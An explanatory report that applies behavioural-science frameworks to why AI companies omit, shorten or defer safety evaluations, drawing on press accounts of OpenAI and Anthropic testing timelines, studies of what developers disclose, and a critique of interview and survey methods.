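# Why AI researchers and engineers skip or shorten safety evaluations

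## What is a skipped safety evaluation, and what is a behavioural diagnosis?

A safety evaluation is a planned test of whether an artificial intelligence (AI) system can cause harm, or already does. It is meant to inform a decision about whether to keep training the system, use it inside the company or release it to customers. Companies that build AI systems sometimes drop planned evaluations, rush them or postpone them until after the product is released. Why they do so is largely a question about how people behave at work. Behavioural scientists have long studied similar questions in medicine, where doctors and nurses also omit steps that guidelines recommend. Much of the evidence about AI comes from interviews at ordinary technology companies about fairness testing, ethics reviews and red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system fail or do harm). Less comes from the laboratories that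 build the most capable models.

### One release decision

In a hypothetical case, a company plans to release a new version of its chat assistant on 1 June. People in distress sometimes write to the assistant at length, and the head of safety worries that it may start to give dangerous advice in long conversations. She plans a three-week test in which six clinicians will play distressed users in 400 conversations and count those in which the assistant gives dangerous advice. If they count more than four, she will recommend against release.

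Her plan follows the steps for a directed test in *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023). The tester picks a risk, turns it into something observable, measures it, and judges the result against a standard of what is safe enough. (The paper also counts open-ended probing as evaluation.) The standard is a value judgement, so the head of safety cannot learn from the 400 conversations that four failures are tolerable and five are not.

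She plans the test but does not control it. The clinicians run it with two engineers, who set up a test version of the assistant. Another company might hire a third-party evaluator, an outside organisation that tests a developer's model. The product division pays for the test from the launch budget. The vice president responsible for the launch date can overrule her and release the assistant on 1 June, whatever the clinicians find or before they have found anything.

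Some companies have a safety framework that limits that freedom, at least on paper. The framework is a set of published rules on which evaluations the company will run and what it will do about the results. According to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, companies began publishing such rules voluntarily in September 2023. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish them, and four more joined later. Twelve companies had published a policy when that paper was written. These policies cover severe risks, so a test like the clinicians' might well fall outside them.

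### Omission, shortening and deferral

The head of safety's plan can fail in several ways. If the clinicians never hold the conversations, that is omission, which means nobody ever runs a planned or required evaluation. If they get four days and manage 60 conversations, that is shortening, which means running an evaluation with less time, fewer tests, less staff or less computing power than planned. If the vice president releases on 1 June and books the clinicians for July, that is deferral, because the evaluation comes after the decision it should have informed. Deferral depends on the order of events, so if the launch had also moved to July, after the test, the company would have been late but would not have deferred the evaluation.

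The harm from shortening an evaluation is easy to underestimate, because the company can still truthfully report that it ran the test. Suppose 2 per cent of conversations would go wrong, twice the rate the head of safety would accept. With 400 independent conversations, the clinicians have about a 90 per cent chance of counting more than four failures, which would lead her to recommend against release. With 60 conversations, they have about a 30 per cent chance of seeing no failures. If nobody lowers the limit of four to match the smaller sample, the assistant has about a 99 per cent chance of passing.

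Some tests are missing for a good reason. Suppose the company also sells a smaller version of the assistant, and the head of safety concludes that it has no capabilities the larger one lacks and reaches the same users through the same product. She may reasonably use the larger version's results for both. Her reason is a claim about risk, and a colleague could challenge it by arguing that the smaller model might be worse at noticing that a user is in trouble and, if so, needs its own test.

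Automation is a slightly harder case. Engineers might write a program that plays the distressed user, scores the replies and gets through 400 conversations in an afternoon. This literally shortens the evaluation, because it takes less time and fewer staff than planned. But if the program catches what the clinicians would have caught, the people deciding on the release have lost no information. Someone has to check that it does, for instance by running both methods on a sample. A rough way to tell a justified decision from an excuse is to ask whether the reason would still hold if the launch were a month later. "The smaller model adds no new risk" would still hold, but "the clinicians were not free until July" would not.

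All these terms need a plan or a requirement to measure against, and neither is well established. Weidinger and colleagues at Google DeepMind called current approaches to safety evaluation heterogeneous and ad hoc, and warned that evaluations can miss important risks as a result. More recently, *Between Rigor and Reality* (2026), a study of the people who build safety benchmarks, pointed to some evidence that industry practice is still often improvised, with internal testing tools that companies rarely share or open to outside scrutiny. Counting omissions will therefore tend to make companies with thin plans look better than they should, because they have fewer planned tests to omit, and it will miss tests that no one thought of.

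In evaluating misinformation, Weidinger and colleagues distinguish between whether a system produces false statements and whether people believe them, which depends on who is reading and how clearly the product labels its output. Effects on public knowledge also depend on institutions such as fact-checkers. A company that plans to test only whether its system produces false statements, and runs that test in full, has a narrow plan but has skipped nothing in the sense used above.

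### From a missing test to its cause

A behavioural diagnosis is a systematic inquiry into why a particular group does or does not do a particular thing, carried out before choosing a remedy. Investigators first specify who should do what differently. They then find out what influences that behaviour, choose a remedy that addresses those influences, and test whether it works.

In *A guide to using the Theoretical Domains Framework of behaviour change*, a manual for health researchers, Atkins, Francis and colleagues (2017) recommend describing an act by who does it, what they do, when, where, how often and with whom. They consider "General practitioners manage diabetes according to guidelines" too vague, and prefer "General practitioners measure the blood glucose of their patients with diabetes every six months". They also advise describing the desired act rather than the fault. For the chat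 assistant, an investigator could study "The two engineers give the clinicians a working test version three weeks before each launch", but "the company should take testing seriously" is too vague to investigate.

Organisations often go straight from the complaint to the remedy. Michie, van Stralen and West (2011), in *The behaviour change wheel*, observed that designers of programmes to change behaviour commonly rely on an unstated common-sense idea of why people act as they do, without formally analysing the behaviour. For example, financial incentives and educational programmes to increase chlamydia testing by general practitioners in the UK and Australia failed or worked only for a while, and *General practice chlamydia testing* suggests lack of theory as a possible reason. The same article cites a randomised trial in which an educational programme built on the method of Michie and colleagues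 increased screening for alcohol problems. Because the comparison group was a waiting list, the trial shows that the programme worked better than no programme, but not that a diagnosis works better than an experienced manager's guess.

One worked example of the full procedure in AI governance concerns record-keeping. A respected non-profit with little money wants development teams at mid-size AI firms to document how they build their models, so that an outside auditor could later trace the process. In the example, research among these firms finds several influences on record-keeping. The teams know of audit trails in other industries but have never kept one. Many use customers' data and fear that detailed records would breach privacy rules. They work to such rushed release cycles that even internal paperwork falls behind. Some like the idea of looking responsible because it would help them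 recruit, while others think small firms are already overregulated.

Those findings narrow the choice of remedy. The non-profit has no power to fine anyone. It could help develop documentation software, but this may do little if firms have no documentation habits for it to support. It could offer a prize for the best audit trail, which would be cheap to extend to many firms, but it would need to find out whether a prize would influence firms that do not expect to win. A pilot trial would come next. The whole example, including the firms, the research and the findings, is invented to show how the steps connect, so it is not evidence about why AI firms keep poor records.

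By contrast, *The Perils of Agency* (2026) supports its diagnosis with interview data. Its researchers spoke to 35 developers at IBM for about an hour each about how they became aware of risks in their products, what motivated them to address those risks, and how able they were to do so. The products were agentic systems, meaning AI that carries out tasks with some independence. The interviews covered product risk in general, of which evaluation is one part.

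### Capability, opportunity, motivation

A list of places to look helps with the second step, finding the influences. Michie and colleagues proposed one called COM-B, in which behaviour (B) requires capability, opportunity and motivation. They drew the idea from two sources. One was a 1991 meeting in the United States, where behavioural theorists agreed that a deliberate act needs skill, a strong intention and no environmental obstacle that makes it impossible. The other was American criminal law, which Michie and colleagues describe as requiring proof of means, opportunity and motive.

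Capability is a person's mental and physical capacity for the act, including knowledge and skill. (The AI industry also uses the word for what a model can do.) Opportunity is everything outside the person that makes the act possible or prompts it. It can be physical, such as time, money and access to the model, or social, such as what colleagues treat as normal. Motivation is whatever in the brain energises and directs behaviour, including habits and emotional reactions as well as plans and deliberate choices. The components influence one another, and the act in turn affects all of them. For example, a team that runs its tests gets better at running them.

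Michie and colleagues discuss a study of general practitioners which found that one worry, that advice on smoking would harm the relationship with the patient, accounted for significant variation in how often doctors gave the advice. They point out that doctors also lacked time, cues and any reward for giving it, so a remedy may need to address more than the worry. If nearly all doctors are short of time, the shortage cannot explain why some give more advice than others, and a study of differences between doctors will not detect its effect. Likewise, a survey comparing engineers who all work to the same launch date would not detect the deadline's effect on skipped tests.

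The Theoretical Domains Framework divides the three components into 14 domains. Cane, O'Connor and Michie (2012), in *Validation of the theoretical domains framework for use in behaviour change*, arrived at these domains by asking experts in behaviour change to sort concepts from many theories into groups. Four belong to capability: knowledge, skills, memory and attention, and the regulation of one's own behaviour. Two belong to opportunity: social influences, and the environment with its resources. The other eight belong to motivation and include professional identity, beliefs about consequences, goals, rewards and emotion. The domains are not sharply separate. Experts who sorted without ready-made labels did not consistently group the concepts in some domains, including the environmental one, though other experts who were given the labels assigned concepts to that domain consistently.

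### One skipped test, three causes

If the company omitted the clinicians' test, the record would show only that no one had held the conversations by 1 June. At least three different explanations would fit that record.

Perhaps the two engineers lacked capability, because they had never built a test that runs over a long conversation and did not know how to keep the assistant's state from one session to the next. Training would help, as would a colleague who has done it before. Perhaps they knew how but lacked opportunity, because they did not receive the final version of the assistant until 29 May. In that case they needed earlier access or a later launch, not training. Or perhaps they had the skill, the model and three free weeks, but lacked motivation. They spent those weeks on a feature because the company pays bonuses for features and the vice president had ignored the last two test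 reports. The company could reward testing, or it could adopt a rule that no version goes out without a signed result. Michie and colleagues would class that rule as restriction, because it closes off the competing option.

Real cases are harder to classify, partly because the categories leave room for interpretation. In *Behavior Matters*, which applies COM-B to data science, Dong, Patil and colleagues (2024) acknowledge this about one of their own proposals, an on-screen prompt that asks analysts to state their goals. The prompt could equally be read as a boost to motivation or as an opportunity for analysts who already cared and needed a reminder. "We had no time" is just as ambiguous. It could reflect a lack of opportunity or low motivation, since people find time for what they rank first. Atkins and colleagues add that people may blame their failures on circumstances more readily than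 on themselves, so they recommend also asking managers and comparing the answers with documents and observation.

### Does the method blame the wrong people?

The main objection to this approach is as much political as scientific. Critics can say that researchers who model individual behaviour will find its causes in individuals, and that these will be the engineers they can reach with a questionnaire rather than the vice president who set the deadline.

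The literature gives the objection some support. Twelve of the fourteen domains in the Theoretical Domains Framework are internal to the person, and Atkins and colleagues themselves note that most of the domains concern individual motivation and capability. Dong and colleagues go further, comparing the repair of algorithms to making safer cigarettes instead of helping smokers quit, and they want to hold data scientists accountable for their patterns of behaviour. In their main, fictional example, a researcher called Maggie decides that a team building a loan-approval model lacks motivation, and puts stories of rejected women applicants into the team's software. Maggie does not ask who set the team's deadline, or whether the team had time to test for discrimination. The paper is a vision paper without data, and to its credit it lists how to work out an analyst's share in a bad outcome as an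 unsolved problem.

There is also evidence that some causes lie with an engineer's managers or company. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026) reviews five years of empirical studies of responsible AI work, the industry's name for work on fairness, privacy, transparency, safety and related concerns. Practitioners in those studies describe having to win support for the work from their teams or leaders. The review also describes profit goals that limit funding for the work, and companies that adopt ethical practices only where these suit the business. An engineer in such a company could be skilled and willing to do the work but lack the support or funding for it.

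An executive's decision is a behaviour too. Michie and colleagues state that COM-B gives no priority to individual, group or environmental causes, and Atkins and colleagues expect some changes to happen at the level of a team or a whole organisation. The investigator only has to describe a different behaviour at the first step, such as "the vice president sets the launch date after the head of safety has told him how long the tests take". The same questions then apply to him. He may not understand what 60 conversations can and cannot detect. He may have no authority to move a date that the board has promised to investors. He may expect a rival to launch in May, and he may expect a bonus if he launches first.

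That reply seems right about the model but a little too simple about how it is used. COM-B can cover the vice president, and even the rival, whose plans are part of his circumstances, but the company can't change the rival's plans by itself, and a remedy might need a regulator or an agreement between companies. Investigators choose whom to study before they analyse anything, and they often choose the people they can reach. Developers are easier to recruit than vice presidents, and a company that commissions a diagnosis of its own testing has some reason to direct investigators towards less senior staff. The 35 interviews in *The Perils of Agency* were with developers. Such interviews can establish what developers know about a launch date and how they work around it, but not why the person who set the date chose it.

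## How often are safety evaluations omitted, shortened or deferred?

Nobody has published a comparison of the safety evaluations AI companies planned with those they ran. It would require, for each model, a list of tests fixed in advance and a dated log of what the testers did. Outsiders usually get neither. A safety framework describes in general terms what a company intends to test. A system card, the report a developer publishes on a model's tests and risks, covers the tests the company chose to write up. A company can therefore drop a planned test without either document mentioning it.

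There is no defensible percentage for the industry, or even for one company. Some insiders could not supply one either. A former OpenAI employee told the newsletter Obsolete in April 2025 that the company's safety work was so compartmentalized that it was never clear what OpenAI had promised or whether anyone had done it. The available evidence comes from people who talked to reporters, researchers who counted what developers disclosed, and a few admissions by the companies themselves. It can show that a particular evaluation was rushed or late, but not how common that is.

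### Days instead of months

The best-known claim about shortened testing is an April 2025 Financial Times report that OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, had recently given staff and outside groups only days to evaluate its models. The report cited eight people familiar with the matter, according to Investing.com's summary, *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). They were employees or outside testers, according to *OpenAI used to test its AI models for months* (2025), a press article reposted by the security vendor JikGuard. Testers had six months to evaluate GPT-4, which came out in 2023. Some now had less than a week, which one person testing at the time called "reckless", according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*.

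Other outlets soon carried the story, including Semafor in *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). They all relied on the same eight people, so their articles add no further evidence.

OpenAI had committed to tests in which specialists train a model further on, for example, biological data, to find out how dangerous it could become if misused that way. These tests need custom datasets and outside experts. According to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, the Financial Times found that OpenAI had run them only on older, less capable models. In the safety report for o3-mini, a newer model, OpenAI mentioned only that the older GPT-4o could solve a specific biological task after further training, and gave no such results for newer models. A stronger model's results can sometimes stand in for a weaker one's,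 but GPT-4o's success does not show how much more a stronger successor could do after the same training.

The other complaint was that testers evaluated checkpoints, intermediate versions of a model that OpenAI was still developing. A former technical employee called this bad practice. OpenAI replied that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models.

OpenAI also pointed to efficiency gains from automated testing. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had a good balance between speed and thoroughness. OpenAI said that no standard required it to train models further for testing, and that it followed best practice and documented what it did. A spokesperson told Obsolete that descriptions of reduced testing were not "very fair".

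The reply is somewhat persuasive, because the length of a testing period is a poor measure of the amount of testing. Three experts who each spend one day a week on a model for 26 weeks do 78 days of work, about as much as the 80 days that 16 full-time experts do in a single week. The first people to test a new kind of model must also invent many of their tests. Later testers can reuse those tests, and a program can do overnight what once took a team a month.

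However, some findings may take time to reach even with more testers. Testers discovered dangerous capabilities in GPT-4 two months into their work, according to a source in Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes again*. Sixteen people working for one week might have missed these capabilities if the testers needed the two months to learn how the model behaved and follow up odd results. But the testers may simply have reached that topic late, in which case a faster schedule would have lost little. The published accounts are compatible with both explanations.

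### GPT-4o in 2024

OpenAI's testing periods had already shrunk by then. In July 2024 the Washington Post reported on the company's testing of GPT-4o that spring, in an article reprinted by the Sun Journal. The model was OpenAI's first big chance to apply its new safety framework for catastrophic risks. Three unnamed people said members of the safety team had felt pressure to rush the tests to meet a May launch date set by OpenAI's leaders. The company invited employees to a launch party before testing began, and the testers then did all the evaluations in one week.

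A member of OpenAI's preparedness team, also unnamed, gave a fuller account. He saw that time would be tight and agreed with company leaders in April that if the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that his team had already tested. The team rehearsed and booked human evaluators in different cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars, so that they could start as soon as the model arrived. It also warned the advisory group that reviews the results to expect little time for its review. He said a week was enough to complete the tests, but conceded that the timing had been "squeezed" and that nobody wanted to repeat it. A spokesperson denied that OpenAI had cut corners and said the company had committed to allowing more time in future.

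Both sides agree that testing took a week, which makes this better evidence than the 2025 account. The testing was shortened only if OpenAI had originally planned to take longer. Nobody has published the original plan, but a team that calls its schedule squeezed presumably wanted more time. The testing does not appear to have been deferred, because the testers finished before the launch and leaders had a fallback if the results were bad.

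The episode is more than two years old and concerns the first big use of a new procedure, so it doesn't show how OpenAI tests today. But it makes the 2025 complaints harder to dismiss, because OpenAI had promised more time for testing, and nine months later people involved in its testing again said they had only days.

### What developers disclose about social impacts

Press accounts cover a handful of launches at one company. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) has a wider scope. Between July and October 2025, the researchers collected 186 reports that developers had issued when releasing a model. They compared these with 248 later sources, mostly studies and leaderboards by outsiders.

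Each source received a score from 0 to 3 on seven topics: bias, sensitive content such as hate speech, unequal performance across groups of people, environmental costs, privacy, financial costs, and the working conditions of people who label data or moderate content. A 0 meant the source contained no evaluation of the topic, and a 1 meant a vague mention, such as a statement that the developer checks for bias. A 2 meant a concrete result with little explanation of the method, and a 3 meant a result with enough detail to interpret. Developers' own reports averaged 0.77, and outsiders' reports averaged 2.64.

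Part of that gap comes from the scoring method. A release report received a zero for every topic it left out, whereas outside studies seem to have been scored only on the topics they chose to examine. A paper on chatbot bias, for example, would not get a lower score for leaving out carbon emissions. Release reports averaged about 0.56 across all topics and about 1.7 on the topics they covered, as calculated from the study's tables. (The published average of 0.77 apparently includes results that developers added later.) Omitted topics therefore account for roughly half of the difference between release reports and outside studies, and less detailed reporting accounts for the rest.

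Even so, half of the release reports had nothing on sensitive content, the topic that developers covered most often. Two-thirds had nothing on bias, 83 per cent had nothing on privacy, and 92 per cent had nothing on the labour of data workers and moderators. Google's models had an average score of 1.30, OpenAI's 0.74 and Anthropic's 0.51. The three models from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, scored zero on everything.

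Reuel and colleagues describe the trend as an uneven decline. The average fell from 1.25 in the third quarter of 2022, when the sample included four models, to 0.28 in the second quarter of 2025, with 22 models, then rose to 0.66 in the next quarter, with 11. Environmental reporting fell the most, from 2.25 to 0.18 over those three years, while bias reporting rose from 0.32 to 1.09 in the final quarter. One developer that discloses more than others can move averages based on so few models, and new developers entering the industry change the makeup of the sample. Comparing each developer's reporting over time avoids the second problem. Meta, for example, reported its bias tests well for OPT and the first two generations of Llama, but only vaguely for its most recent release in the sample.

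These findings don't show that developers skipped the tests, because a company may test a model for bias and leave out a bad result because it dislikes it, or a good one because nobody asked for it. Reuel and colleagues also did not assess the quality of the reported tests. They studied social impacts, not dangerous capabilities such as helping to make a biological weapon, and they excluded joint evaluations with government institutes and specialist testers because these dealt with topics outside the study's seven. The scores therefore don't show how much testing for weapons risks a developer did, if any.

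### Ten people explain the gaps

To find out why so much was missing, Reuel and colleagues interviewed ten people who had direct experience with social impact evaluations. Five worked for companies, two for non-profits that build models or evaluations, two at universities and one at a civil society organisation. The interviews lasted 45 to 90 minutes each and took place in September 2025 and, according to an appendix, October.

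Some of their reasons would lead a company to skip a test entirely. One interviewee, who works on model design at an American company, said evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us." A French evaluator said most of the seven topics lack meaningful tests and new ones take a long time to design. Someone at a non-profit cited a shortage of research staff. In COM-B terms, the first reason is about motivation and the other two are mainly about opportunity.

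Other reasons explain only why a company would not report results. An evaluation developer at a Canadian company said that the environment had become a touchy subject and that companies report nothing to avoid looking bad. The American model designer said that bias gets reasonable consideration but that, in the current political climate, "it's something we downplay." This could mean fewer tests, fewer published results or both. A university evaluator said that sensitive content gets more attention because companies already treat toxic output as a risk to their reputation.

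These explanations are plausible, but the study cannot show how much each one matters. The researchers recruited people through professional contacts and then through the interviewees' own contacts. In their interview guide, they instructed interviewers to show charts of the reporting trends before asking what had caused them, which invites people to explain a decline they might not have noticed in their own work. Some answers were also about other firms. For instance, the American designer described how intensively OpenAI and Anthropic test for sensitive content, but the study doesn't identify the designer as an employee of either.

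### Safety reports that came late or never

Developers sometimes publish missing information after a model's release. In Reuel and colleagues' dataset, 13 per cent of developers' individual results appeared after release. OpenAI published fairness results for GPT-3.5 a year and a half after launch. Google and the French company Mistral took between six months and a year and a half to publish the environmental impacts of Gemini 2.0 and Mistral Large. By then, customers had already chosen their models. Late publication does not prove that an evaluation was deferred, though, since the developer may have had the results earlier.

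Reports on dangerous capabilities have gaps too. In *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) checked whether the developers of seven systems had reported two kinds of test. One measures what a model can do before the developer adds safeguards, and the other checks whether the safeguards work. OpenAI had reported both for its o1 model. Anthropic had reported only the first kind for Claude 3.5, and Google only the second for Gemini 1.5. Meta claimed to have tested Llama 3.1 for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, but gave the outcome in one vague sentence. DeepSeek had reported no safety evaluation of its R1 model.

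When Bowen and colleagues made their comparison, OpenAI had rated the model behind Deep Research, its automated research tool, as "medium" risk and promised to publish a system card later. In April 2025 it released GPT-4.1 without a safety report, as Obsolete noted the next day. In both cases, OpenAI had published nothing detailed at that point, so readers could only guess at what it had tested.

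A more recent delay was shorter. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 referred to the company's commitment to write reports on sabotage risk, the risk that a model contributes to a catastrophe through its own autonomous actions. Anthropic released the model on 5 February 2026. The 53-page report, which put the risk at "very low but not negligible", followed on 11 February, according to SOFX's *Anthropic Safety Report Finds AI Model Assisted Chemical Weapon Development in Testing* (2026). If Anthropic had not finished the analysis by the release, it deferred work that its own decision-makers needed, but it may have finished by then and spent the six days preparing the report for publication.

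Critics also dispute the timing for a later Anthropic model, Mythos. *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required* argues that the company owed the public a discussion of the risks as soon as its launch partners got access, weeks before the announcement. The argument depends on what counts as a public release, which Anthropic's policy does not define. Giving outside organisations access is at least a deployment decision, so the complaint has substance, but it concerns when Anthropic published rather than when it tested the model.

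Some delays are planned. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic said that it publishes a system card with each model and expected to publish the broader risk reports every three to six months. On that schedule, a model can be in use for months before a risk report covers it.

### What Anthropic has admitted

The clearest admission of a late evaluation also comes from Anthropic, which disclosed in October 2024 that it had completed its most recent round three days late. The first version of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, required the company to repeat certain evaluations every three months. The disclosure, preserved by the policy archive ConductAtlas, lists the delay among a small number of shortfalls.

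A three-day delay is trivial, and a late evaluation counts as deferred only if someone decided to postpone it. The admission is valuable mainly because it required a written interval, a record of when the tests finished, and a company willing to compare the two in public. The same comparison at other companies might show no delays or delays of months.

Anthropic had also replaced the autonomy tests named in the policy, which were meant to show whether a model could carry out long tasks on its own. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* quotes the company's explanation that the named tasks were placeholders and that the new ones measured the same thing better. If so, the company technically omitted a test but lost no information. An outsider would need to see both sets of results to check this.

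The disclosure came with a new version of the policy, which *Anthropic announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* described as more flexible. Anthropic has revised the policy several times since. The July 2026 *Responsible Scaling Policy* is still voluntary, and Anthropic expects to keep updating it. Anyone counting omissions would have to use the version in force on the day of each decision, because a missed requirement can be removed in the next version.

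A company can also run every planned test and learn too little. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, gives an example from Anthropic's February 2026 risk report in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026). Opus 4.6 scored so high on most of Anthropic's autonomy tests that they could no longer measure how much more it could do, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees to judge whether the model could automate the work of its junior researchers.

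Anthropic has not put an internal system called Model 2 through its full set of pre-deployment tests, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. This may be the most consequential recent case of incomplete testing. The commentator Zvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, quotes the company as describing Model 2 as "somewhat more capable than Mythos 5". Anthropic has no plan to release the model, as Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

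Those tests have no release decision to inform. But a company also decides whether to let its own staff use a model, and Anthropic's risk report treats harm from internal use as a real possibility. If Anthropic had planned to run the full set of tests before that decision, it omitted or deferred some of them. If it had planned a smaller set for internal models and ran it, it skipped nothing, though the plan may still have been inadequate.

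### The documented cases

"Unreported" means that a developer did not publish an evaluation with the release, whatever it had tested in private.

| Case | Classification | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI tests GPT-4o in one week, 2024 | Probable shortening | Fairly strong. Unnamed insiders and an OpenAI representative agree on the week, but no original schedule is public. |
| OpenAI gives testers days instead of months, 2025 | Possible shortening | Moderate. Eight unnamed people spoke to one newspaper. OpenAI disputes that testing became less rigorous. |
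| OpenAI runs specialised misuse tests only on older models, 2025 | Possible omission | Moderate. The o3-mini safety report fits the claim, but no detailed test plan is public. |
| Anthropic finishes evaluations three days late, 2024 | Late, with no deferral shown | Strong. The company admitted it. |
| Developers leave social impacts out of release reports, 2018–2025 | Unreported | Strong on disclosure, from the 186 reports that Reuel and colleagues scored. Weak on whether anyone skipped a test. |
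| DeepSeek reports no safety evaluation of R1, 2025 | Unreported | Moderate on disclosure, from one comparison by Bowen and colleagues. No evidence on testing. |
| OpenAI releases GPT-4.1 without a safety report, 2025 | Unreported | Moderate on disclosure, from a report the next day. No evidence on testing. |
| Anthropic publishes the Opus 4.6 sabotage report six days after release, 2026 | Unreported at release, possible deferral | Strong on the dates. Weak on when Anthropic finished the analysis. |
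| Anthropic gives partners Mythos before publishing a risk discussion, 2026 | Unreported at first access | Weak. One critic's disputed reading of the policy. |
| Anthropic uses Model 2 internally without the full set of tests, 2026 | Possible omission or deferral | Weak to moderate. The Next Web reported the gap, but what Anthropic had planned is unclear. |

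## How do researchers find the causes, and how reliable are their methods?

Confirming that testing was rushed doesn't establish why, and researchers usually try to find the cause by asking the people involved. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, the August 2026 review by Wesley Deng and colleagues, illustrates how much the field depends on such accounts.

### The 161 studies

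Deng and colleagues searched for peer-reviewed papers published between 2018 and August 2025, and the earliest they found was from 2019. They kept empirical studies that dealt with AI rather than software in general and had industry practitioners among their participants. This ruled out papers that only tried out a new tool, and studies whose only participants were academics, public-sector developers or users. The researchers started with 45 papers they already knew, searched databases by keyword, and followed citations in both directions until they found nothing new.

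Of the resulting 161 papers, 106 used interviews, 28 used surveys and 26 used workshops. Three used contextual inquiry, in which a researcher watches and questions people while they work. Two used controlled experiments. The counts overlap because 18 of the workshop papers also used interviews.

The participants were mostly Western. Only nine papers included anyone from Asia, while 62 included people from the United Kingdom or the rest of Europe. The review gives inconsistent figures for the United States, with 130 papers in one passage and about 38 per cent of studies in another. It also reports interview samples of 12 to 55 people with a standard deviation of 25.8, which is impossible for that range. These errors don't change the broad picture, but the exact counts may be unreliable.

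A bigger limitation is that the review says little about the laboratories that build the most capable models. Most of the studies concern older kinds of machine learning, and Deng and colleagues say future research should cover OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind. A deadline that leads a bank's software supplier to skip a fairness test may also lead OpenAI to skip a bioweapons test, but these studies cannot confirm it. The studies also focus on engineers, responsible AI specialists and designers, and much less on the product managers, lawyers and executives who help decide when a product is ready.

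The review counts how many papers mention each problem. More than 120, for instance, mention that companies give responsible AI work a low priority. Researchers clearly hear this complaint often, but a paper counts once whether two of its interviewees or all of them made it, so the total cannot show how often low priority prevents an evaluation.

### Asking people

Interviews are good for reconstructing a sequence of events. An interviewer can ask an engineer what she did on the day the model arrived, who told her to stop testing and what she worked on next. The answers may reveal a cause that nobody would have thought to put in a questionnaire.

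They can also mislead if the two people use the same words differently. An engineer might say he tests for safety and mean that he checks whether the application crashes. *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer* (2025), a study of people who build products with AI, dealt with this sensibly by asking interviewees an open question about "AI safety" and analysing the concrete failures they described. It then had survey participants rate those failures instead of the abstract phrase.

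Surveys reach more people and let researchers compare groups. If engineers with short schedules report fewer completed tests, the schedule may be the cause. But managers who set short schedules may also care less about testing, and researchers have trouble separating these two effects with a single survey.

Some surveys measure approval of safety evaluations rather than the reasons for skipping or shortening them. For *AGI Safety Governance Practices*, a 2023 report, researchers wrote to 92 experts from AI laboratories, universities and civil society, and 51 replied. Of these, 98 per cent agreed that laboratories should evaluate models for dangerous capabilities before deployment. Near-universal approval can't explain why one laboratory tests more than another.

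Repeating a survey can reveal change if the samples are comparable. Oldfield and colleagues repeated a 2019 survey of commercial machine-learning teams and found that a larger share of respondents considered fairness important. Deng and colleagues point out in their review that the two surveys sampled people differently, so some of the change may be due to differences in who responded. They also describe a study that avoided this problem by interviewing the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023.

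Workshops bring together people from different jobs, with an average of 12 participants in the reviewed papers. If an engineer and a lawyer draft a test plan together, a researcher may discover that each expects the other to approve the test data. But a workshop doesn't recreate the pressure of a launch date, and an engineer is unlikely to say in front of her manager that he told her to drop a test.

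### How far to trust people's accounts of themselves

The first difficulty with all of these methods is that they rely on volunteers. In *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 AI safety and ethics researchers about the value of research with human participants, and interviewed 17 of them. They acknowledge that the people who agreed to an interview were probably already involved in such research. Similarly, an engineer who considers safety testing pointless has little reason to spend an hour discussing it. Interview studies of skipped tests therefore probably include too many people who wanted to test but could not, which would make lack of opportunity look more important than it is and lack of motivation look less important.

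Confidentiality agreements add to the problem because they may prevent an employee from naming the model, the date or the person who made the decision. Anonymity helps less if only three people in the company work on a test. Employees may also doubt that speaking up is safe. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* reported that OpenAI's internal channels for raising concerns ran through its legal team, which would also defend the company against any complaint. Staff who distrust an official channel may be just as wary of an outside researcher.

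Memory is unreliable too, especially once people know how a launch turned out. They easily remember a skipped test as unnecessary if the launch was uneventful, but after a scandal, several may sincerely remember having warned about it.

People also like to look good, which can bias their survey answers. *An Empirical Study on Decision-Making Aspects in Responsible Software Engineering for AI* (2025) asked practitioners to rate themselves and their employers on five-point scales. Respondents tended to rate their own sense of responsibility and the influence of their personal values highly. Their ratings of company training in ethical development were more mixed, with more people choosing the lowest score than the highest. The ratings may be accurate, since conscientious people can work for companies with poor training, but we would also expect this pattern if respondents judged themselves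 more kindly than their employers.

The same bias can lead people to blame a deadline for what was partly their own choice. Researchers can check for this by looking at launches that were delayed for an unrelated reason, such as a fault in the billing system. If the team used the extra time to finish its tests, the deadline was probably a real cause. If it built another feature instead, the team or its manager had other priorities.

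Interviews are still useful, because only the engineer can say whether she thought a test was worth running. Some answers deserve more trust than others. "I had three free weeks and didn't bother" is more believable than "I had no time", because the speaker gains nothing by saying it.

### Observation, documents, incidents, leaks and experiments

Observing teams at work avoids some of these problems. A researcher who attends a team's weekly meetings may see a planned test shrink from three weeks to four days without anyone quite deciding to shorten it. Participants would have trouble recalling that a year later. But people behave differently when watched, and companies can refuse access or offer only their best-run team. Observation is also slow, so a researcher may see one launch in the time it takes to interview 30 people about theirs. Deng and colleagues call for more long-term fieldwork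 but acknowledge that it is hard to arrange.

Scoring published documents requires no inside access. A scorer applies the same rules to every company, and anyone can check the result, but the scorer may give credit for wording. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave xAI 75 per cent for a "strong speak-up culture" because its safety framework promised anonymous reporting and protection for whistleblowers. It gave xAI 50 per cent for risk culture, partly because the framework mentioned employee surveys. These passages show what xAI promised, but not whether any employee ever reported a skipped test or what happened next.

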